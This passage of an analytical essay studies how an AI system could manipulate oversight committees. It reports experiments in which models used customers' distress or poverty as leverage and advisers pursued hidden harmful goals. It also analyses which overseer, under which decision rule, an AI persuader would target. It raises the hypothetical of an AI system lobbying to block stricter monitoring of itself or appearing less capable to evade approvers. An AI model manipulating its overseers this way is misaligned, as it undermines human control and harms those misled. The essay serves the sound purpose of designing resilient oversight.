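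Fourteen of the models promoted the company's option, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do so. Among the nine open models, stating the goal plainly raised the share of replies that used the customer's situation as leverage. The increase was 10.4 points greater for customers short of money than for those who said money was no issue, and 6.7 points greater for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who admitted knowing little about the subject were treated this way slightly less often than knowledgeable ones, and having nobody to consult made no difference. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

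The customers' messages were scripted, so the study measures what the models tried to do, not whether it would have worked. Jiang and colleagues cite *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study with 10,101 participants, which found that how readily a model manipulates doesn't reliably predict how effective its manipulation is.

Unlike these customers, who announced their money troubles, overseers rarely announce their approval thresholds, so a system would have to find them out. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested that skill. A persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policies by revealing facts about them. The target was a simple program that always chose the policy that best fitted its values and the facts it knew. Revealing two particular facts would make it choose the persuader's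 policy, but revealing everything would make it choose another. The persuader therefore had to learn what the target knew and wanted.

| Persuader | Success when it could see the target's knowledge and values | Success when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 65% | 6% |
| Humans | 22% | 29% |

When o3 had to ask, it did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than the humans and revealed about twice as many facts. The model dates from April 2025, and newer ones may be much better at this. An AI system that can read committee members' past votes and comments is closer to the left-hand column, while one that meets them for the first time is closer to the right-hand column.

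Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people playing the same role. When the persuaders could not see the targets' knowledge and values, o3 now succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%, but each had fewer than 50 conversations, so the gap may be due to chance. People evidently responded to things that the program ignored. An AI system may therefore be able to persuade people without understanding them. It would then have less need to tell committee members apart, because if the same message persuades everyone, it also persuades the pivotal member.

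Tailoring messages to a person's psychological profile made them clearly more persuasive in some studies, but only slightly more in others. General traits also predict only weakly who will be persuaded. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an AI adviser. People switched to a harmful option in 42% of emotional dilemmas when the adviser had a hidden harmful goal, compared with 13% when it was neutral. People with lower self-esteem tended to make more harmful financial choices, but the links with unemployment and trust in AI were too weak to rule out chance. Most participants thought the manipulative advisers were helpful.

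*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion. People who scored higher were easier to persuade, but the link was reliable in only one of three experiments and in the pooled data. The clearest predictor was a dislike of effortful thinking. An AI system with only a personality profile of each overseer would probably often misjudge which of them it could persuade. Past decisions on similar proposals should be more informative, because they bear directly on an overseer's threshold.

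### Committees and juries made up of AI models

Zaman and colleagues ran 13,590 scenarios, some of which resemble a panel of overseers more closely than an inbox does. In one task, a committee of five AI models rated four candidates. One member had a private connection to a candidate, and the other four were neutral. The members rated the candidates privately, discussed them for two rounds and rated them again.

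Zaman and colleagues mainly measured how far the connected member's first private rating favoured its candidate over comparable ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, when permitted to manipulate, favoured its candidate by an average of 19.7 points on a 20-point scale. Across the six models, the quality of the candidates affected this bias about 1.8 times as much as the instructions did. These biases are large, but the member formed them before the discussion began, so they don't show whether it persuaded anyone or whom it tried to persuade. Zaman and colleagues also didn't vary the committee's decision rule.

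Another task did measure persuasion. Two AI debaters argued about a factual claim in front of three AI jurors. Claude Opus 4.7 always defended the truth, and one of the six models argued for the false side. The strength of the jurors' initial leaning towards the false side affected the outcome four times as much as the debater's incentives and eight times as much as its instructions. Zaman and colleagues conclude that jurors' prior views matter more than the persuader's skill, which is plausible, although incentives and instructions are not quite the same as skill.

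This result fits the models in which a member's starting belief and threshold largely determine how much evidence is needed. It may understate the effect of prior views, because the debates used only claims on which the panel's average belief was between 35% and 65%, so no panel started out firmly opposed. The measure was also the jurors' average belief rather than a verdict. A persuader could raise that average by making a juror who already agreed more certain, which would not help under unanimity.

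How manipulative a model was in one task barely predicted how manipulative it was in another. The correlation between the models' manipulation rankings averaged 0.055 across five of the tasks, and the most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative at selling products. An organisation that wants to know how a system would treat its panel should therefore test the system on a similar panel.

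### AI agents in human groups

AI systems may also be members of the deciding group, where they can affect the outcome without trying to persuade anyone in particular. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put humans and AI agents together in groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, participants worked in random pairs to describe the same abstract shape, then saw each other's descriptions. They did better when their descriptions matched, so groups gradually settled on a shared way of describing it.

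| Share of AI agents | Agreement at the end, compared with all-human groups |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 4% higher |

When there were few agents, they tended to adapt to the humans. When agents made up a third or more of the group, the humans moved towards the agents' language more than the reverse. At 75% agents, the group agreed well again, but it described the shape the way the agents did, by listing triangles and squares, rather than as the rabbits and sitting figures that humans talked about.

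The agents had this influence partly because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less, so a human who met several agents in a row would hear much the same thing each time. People were generally reluctant to copy partners they believed were AI. In the groups with the most agents, this reluctance disappeared and people were less satisfied with the final description, but only six people took part in those groups, so these results are tentative.

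Nobody voted in this experiment, and describing a shape has no right answer or serious consequences. But human groups often talk until they agree and then vote the same way, as the laboratory experiments on juries found. If several AI participants enter that discussion with the same view, they may shift every member a little, and a search for a single targeted member would miss this influence.

### AI reviewers under unanimity and majority

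Organisations may also use AI models as the approvers. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, asked AI models to judge answers to 120 user requests. Human raters had already scored the answers from 0 to 4. Sun and colleagues treated the 48 answers scored 3 or 4 as good enough to approve and the other 72 as too poor.

They formed every possible panel of one, two, three, five or seven members from eight small models, which gives 156 panels. They applied both unanimity and majority rule to each panel, and read the models' replies in both a strict and a more forgiving way, for a total of 624 configurations. With the more forgiving reading, single models approved between 19 and 67 of the 72 poor answers, while panels of seven under majority rule approved between 42 and 50.

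The larger panels were more predictable but not better overall, since the median number of poor answers approved was 44 or 45 at every odd panel size, including one. Five of the eight models approved more than half of the poor answers, so a majority vote was unlikely to be strict. The range narrowed partly because any two panels of seven drawn from the same eight models share at least six members.

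Unanimity didn't help much when the members made the same mistakes. The strictest model, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 poor answers alone. Adding Gemma 4 E4B and requiring both to approve cut this to 17, but only because Gemma gave no usable vote on the other two. It never voted against a poor answer that Qwen had approved. A third model, Ministral 3 3B, then made a large difference, in a direction that depended on the rule:

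| Panel | Poor answers approved |
|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 19 |
| Qwen and Gemma, both must approve | 17 |
| All three models, all must approve | 13 |
| All three models, two must approve | 34 |

Under majority rule, Gemma and Ministral could outvote the strictest member. Unanimity prevented this but blocked more good answers, partly because one unusable vote left the decision pending.

Sun and colleagues also give a formula for how shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. If every pair of *n* reviewers has an error correlation of *ρ*, the share of reviewers who are wrong varies as much as it would in a panel of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, seven reviewers count as 1.75 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 2. An argument that misleads one such reviewer will probably mislead others too, so an AI persuader that finds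 one may not need to know which reviewer is pivotal.

This study had no persuader, since the answers were fixed before the models saw them. But the spread between single models shows how much a persuader could gain from approver shopping. Someone free to choose any one of the eight models as the reviewer could have had 67 of the 72 poor answers approved. With Qwen3.5 9B as the designated approver, only 19 would have passed, although that model also withheld approval from 19 of the 48 good answers.

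### Does an AI persuader respond to the decision rule?

None of the experiments so far has both varied the decision rule and recorded which members an AI persuader approaches. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders spoke to one person at a time, and nobody's opinion depended on anyone else's vote. In Williams and colleagues' training, each user's feedback counted separately, so training rewarded the model for finding the users who were easiest to win over, but not for finding one whose vote would decide the outcome. Sun and colleagues compared decision rules, but without a persuader.

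Another of Zaman and colleagues' tasks provides indirect evidence that AI models change their behavior when the rules change which behavior benefits them. Two models divided 100 tokens according to how much each claimed to value them, with a penalty for exaggerating. When the penalty was high enough that lying could never benefit a model, five of the six models tested almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. Working out that a penalty outweighs the gain from lying is simpler than working out which of five people has the deciding vote, but a system that can identify the deciding voter would probably adjust its behavior in a similar way.

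A direct test would give an AI persuader the same proposal and the same five members under each decision rule, and count how much effort it spends on each member. The existing evidence suggests several patterns that such a test could distinguish:

| What guides the AI's effort | Unanimity | Majority | Single sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision rule | Holdout | Median member | Most lenient member |
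| Objections, as with the consultants | Strictest member | Strictest member | Strictest member |
| Susceptibility, as in Williams and colleagues' training | Easiest member to move | Easiest member to move | Easiest member to move |
| Nothing about the members | Everyone equally | Everyone equally | Everyone equally |

A test under unanimity alone couldn't separate the first two patterns. The test should also change the status quo while keeping the number of votes the same. When one vote is enough, switching from approving a project to stopping one moves the binding threshold from 0.4 to 0.9, and a system that considered only the number of votes would miss this change.

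## Choosing approval and stopping rules when persuasion is expected

A group that knows how its decision rule determines the persuader's target can choose the rule accordingly. It could even choose the target itself by giving the whole decision to the member who is hardest to satisfy. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, no voting rule does better. Compared with any other rule, the group approves at least as many good projects and no more bad ones, and its members spend no more effort on investigating.

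### Letting the most demanding member decide

In Akkar's model, all members want to approve good projects and refuse bad ones, but their approval thresholds differ. A lobbyist who wants the project approved whether it is good or bad chooses a test, runs it at no cost and publishes the result. Each member can then investigate privately, at a personal cost, before the members all vote at the same time. The voting rule can be a simple majority, use weighted votes or vetoes, or leave part of the decision to chance.

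As in Caillaud and Tirole's model of costly reading, a member who decides alone investigates only if their belief falls between a lower and an upper cut-off. The proof has four steps:

1. The lobbyist never leaves a sole decider between the cut-offs. An investigation would sometimes end with the decider refusing a project that might still be good, and the lobbyist can avoid those refusals by supplying better evidence itself.
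2. The lobbyist's best test therefore either shows for certain that the project is bad or raises belief exactly to the upper cut-off. Every good project passes, and nobody pays for an investigation.
3. The higher the upper cut-off, the fewer bad projects pass. Akkar calls the member with the highest one the most demanding member.
4. Suppose the group uses a different rule and the lobbyist runs the same test. A favourable result would convince any member who was deciding alone, and investigating is worth most to someone who decides alone. So nobody investigates and the project passes. The lobbyist can therefore get at least as many approvals under any other rule, and since good projects already all pass, any extra approvals go to bad ones.

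The most demanding member may not be the one with the highest threshold. Suppose the five members start with a belief of 0.3 that the project is good, and only the member with a threshold of 0.6 has time to read its full file. Reading it reveals the truth and takes effort worth 5% of the loss from a wrong approval. By the earlier formula for reading that takes effort, this member will approve the project unread only at a belief of 0.95 or more, while the member with a threshold of 0.9, who has no time to read, will approve at 0.9.

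| Rule | Belief the persuader must create | Proposals approved | Bad projects approved, as a share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.75 | 40% | 10% |
| Member at 0.9 decides alone | 0.9 | 33% | 3.3% |
| Member at 0.6 decides alone | 0.95 | 32% | 1.6% |

Under majority rule, a belief of 0.75 produces four yes votes if members vote on what they believe. The member at 0.6 then can't change the result, so reading the file would be wasted effort. Unanimity would do as well as the rule in the last row, because that member's vote would again decide the outcome. An organisation that wants a sole decider should therefore look for someone who is cautious and can also check the evidence with little effort.

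### What the theorem assumes

Members have to agree about which projects are good. If some projects suit the engineer but harm the safety lead, making the safety lead the sole decider would block projects the engineer has good reason to want.

The lobbyist must also be able to run whatever test it likes, and Akkar gives an example of what happens otherwise. Two members have thresholds of 0.8 and 0.6 and start at a belief of 0.5. Only two tests exist. One moves belief to either 0.2 or 0.8, and the other moves it to either 0 or 0.6. The lobbyist picks whichever test is more likely to convince the person deciding:

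| Sole decider | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| Member at 0.8 | 80% | 20% |
| Member at 0.6 | 100% | 67% |

The stricter member now makes one kind of error more often. Both members would still be better off with the stricter member deciding, given the gains and losses Akkar assigns them. But if the second test were the only one available, the stricter member would never approve anything. The choice of tests could be that limited for AI systems, since evaluations aren't available at every level of precision.

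Akkar argues that the theorem still holds if the lobbyist can send members separate messages. But it depends on members updating correctly, and if a sole decider misunderstands a test, there is no colleague whose vote could correct the mistake.

Akkar also makes a less obvious assumption about what members expect of each other. When several outcomes are consistent with rational behaviour, Akkar selects the one the lobbyist likes best, in which nobody investigates after a favourable result because nobody expects anyone else to. Members who did expect their colleagues to investigate might find it worthwhile too. Such a committee could perhaps do better than a sole decider, but Akkar leaves the question open.

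### Unanimity and the incentive to check

Alonso and Câmara reach a similar conclusion about unanimity in a model where members can't investigate for themselves. If members rank the possible circumstances in the same order and would all agree on the decision once they knew the facts, they all prefer a rule that requires more votes, up to unanimity.

Even the most lenient member does better under a stricter rule. In the five-member example, the member with a threshold of 0.4 gains 1.5 from a good project for every 1 lost on a bad one. With a starting belief of 0.3, that member's average payoff is zero under single sign-off, 0.25 under majority rule and about 0.42 under unanimity. Good projects pass under all three rules. Under the stricter rules, the lenient member can no longer approve a project alone, but the test is more informative and lets fewer bad projects through.

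Members who would disagree even with all the facts may want different rules. Someone who likes projects of middling quality could find unanimity too strict. Alonso and Câmara show that each member then has a favourite number of required votes and likes other numbers less the further they are from it. If a simple majority would refuse the proposal without further evidence, most members still prefer any larger requirement to a simple majority. They may prefer to keep simple majority if it would already approve the proposal.

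Members could do even better by promising to refuse anything that hasn't had a fully informative test, and then voting by simple majority. But most of them would want to break that promise after a very good, imperfect test. A required number of votes is much easier to enforce.

The case for unanimity weakens when members must gather their own information. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico 2004) models a committee in which each member pays to gather information before voting and there is no outside persuader. In this model, a rule that requires a large majority to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough, regardless of the members' preferences or how much the information costs. An earlier version, *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals* (Persico 2000), reports that the result also holds when members differ from one another.

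Under unanimity, a reviewer's work affects the outcome only if everyone else votes yes, so reviewers with weak tests may reasonably decide not to bother. If five reviewers follow tests that are right 70% of the time, any one reviewer's four colleagues will all favour a good project only 24% of the time, compared with 81% if the tests are right 95% of the time.

Zhao (2019), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, adds that requiring more votes for one decision makes the other more likely, so members who already lean towards the other have less reason to investigate. When approval must be unanimous, those members are the sceptics. Yet Zhao finds that unanimity is part of the best design when the designer can also choose the members.

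The choice of members also matters in *Biased Experts, Majority Rule, and the Optimal Composition of Committee* (Name Correa and Yildirim, 2020), where experts each assess one aspect of a project and may care too much about their own specialty. Someone who is more reluctant than the experts to change the status quo should appoint the most specialty-minded experts when approval takes a moderate number of votes, but only moderately specialty-minded ones when it takes nearly all of them. Experts who care about the whole project infer more from their vote being decisive, which makes them too willing to approve when a decisive vote means that many colleagues have already said yes.

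These results conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different sources of information. The case for unanimity or a demanding sole decider is strong when an independent tester will publish whatever it finds. If the AI system supplies its own results and can leave some out, the group depends on members doing their own checks, and Persico's warning applies. An organisation could then assign each check to a named person rather than rely on the voting rule to encourage it.

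### When the persuader uses pressure

Akkar's lobbyist can only supply evidence. A real persuader might also threaten a sole decider, flatter them or work on them for months, and everyone knows whom to approach. In the five-member example, unanimity sets the same bar for shared evidence as sole sign-off by the member at 0.9, but it gives more protection if the persuader gets that member to approve everything. If that member decides alone, every project then passes, including the 70% that are bad. Under unanimity, the persuader still has to satisfy the member at 0.75, so at most 40% of projects pass, made up of the 30% that are good and another 10% that are bad.

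Extra committee members may help even if they add no knowledge. Name Correa and Yildirim cite their own 2018 finding that enlarging a committee can deter outsiders from capturing it, even though the new members are likely to rubber-stamp decisions. *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022) presents a model without a persuader in which the best committee is small but always has more than one member.

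Picking the decider at random for each proposal removes the known target, but it gives up the benefit of choosing the most demanding member. A veto can also affect who gets appointed, because managers who expect a safety lead to block their projects may choose someone more agreeable. An adviser with no power to block projects may be more useful if they find problems that the agreeable veto holder would miss.

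### Hard to start, easy to stop

If a project needs every overseer's consent to start and any one of them can stop it, the strictest overseer's threshold decides both whether it starts and whether it continues. This protects well against bad projects but exposes good ones to interruption. Suppose five overseers judge independently, and each notices a serious problem half the time and has a 2% chance each month of seeing one that isn't there. If any one can stop the project, the group catches 97% of real problems but interrupts a good project in nearly 10% of months. If stopping takes three votes, the group almost never interrupts a good project but catches only half of the real problems.

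A pause can provide most of both benefits. Any one member could halt the work for three days, and it would then resume unless three members voted to keep it stopped. If the pause gave the others time to investigate properly, and each then recognised a real problem 90% of the time, the group would still catch about 97% of real problems. A false alarm would usually delay the work by three days. But the median member would decide whether the project ended for good, so a persuader could target that member during the pause instead.

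*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar combination. Four groups would all have to approve a risky deployment or the development of a model past a checkpoint, and each could call a halt in an emergency to allow time to consider the problem. The essay argues that this rule would have prevented the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not veto. It also warns that a company can easily ignore these rules if it isn't committed to them.

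Which rule is cautious depends on what the group is voting on. Suppose the five members are considering stricter monitoring of the AI research system, and the system would prefer the old arrangement. If the change needs all five votes, the system has to persuade only one member to block it, probably the one who worries most about delays. To make the system satisfy the strictest member every time, the organisation would have to require all five votes to give it more freedom and only one to give it less. But then anyone who wants to obstruct useful work would also need only one member's support.

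### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI uses different rules for releasing a model and for continuing to train one. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for releases, Leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group may recommend approving a deployment, evaluating the model further, or strengthening protections.

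Leadership is therefore pivotal, and the advisory group has no veto. A persuader could ignore the group's objections if Leadership would overrule them. But if Leadership usually follows the group's advice, the group may be the better target because Leadership trusts its endorsement. Leadership may be one target or several, depending on who belongs to it and how they settle disagreements.

Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the board committee can delay launches over safety concerns. A persuader therefore has a second body to satisfy whenever the committee would otherwise delay a launch, though it can also wait for the delay to end. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit whose board the committee belongs to, says that the committee's remit covers safety and security across all of OpenAI. Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed to the committee,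 could cast the deciding vote there but is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

Legal duties can also affect a director's approval threshold. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, and not shareholders' financial interests. If profit made up half the gain a director saw in a launch, ignoring it would raise the director's threshold from 0.6 to 0.75. Ignoring financial losses would lower the threshold.

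Some of the most important decisions come before anyone votes on a release. Models that reach the framework's "High" capability level need safeguards before deployment, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development. Whoever judges a model's capabilities therefore helps decide which protections apply. OpenAI classed its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. Astra was the first model the company had put at that level.

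During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. A persuader that could make a model look less capable might avoid the approvers altogether.

The people who supply the evidence matter for the same reason. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, so the division of roles may change.

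OpenAI's rules for training give individuals more power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to address Californian and European law, mainly covers models already in use.

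*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's training guidelines. Someone other than the safety case's author writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond to it. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The board committee can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) notes that OpenAI is still putting the recommendations into practice and expects to change them.

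| Decision | Who makes the case or recommends | Who decides | Who can stop it | Who is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board committee can delay it | Leadership, and the committee if it is inclined to object |
| Continuing a training run | Training team, with a separate dissent report | Senior reviewers, each with a veto | Any one of those reviewers | The reviewer who is hardest to satisfy |
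| Continuing after a serious safety alert | Monitoring system | Whoever may acknowledge the alert | Automatic pause if nobody acknowledges it in time | Possibly the most lenient person who may acknowledge it |

For training runs, the dissent report should make it harder for the training team to control what the reviewers see. It also gives the reviewers a reason to read the safety case, although each veto holder may still hope that another will read it. The research leader may want the run to go ahead, and their veto would then add little. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to counter this by holding the leaders in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

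The automatic pause changes the default, so that a run stops if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. How well this works depends on what counts as a response. If any engineer on duty can acknowledge an alert without investigating it, the run continues on a single sign-off, even though the original approval needed every reviewer. Neither 卜 nor IT之家 reports who can restart a paused run, or whether a team can resubmit a vetoed run to different reviewers. If the training team can restart a run alone, a reviewer's veto may only delay it.
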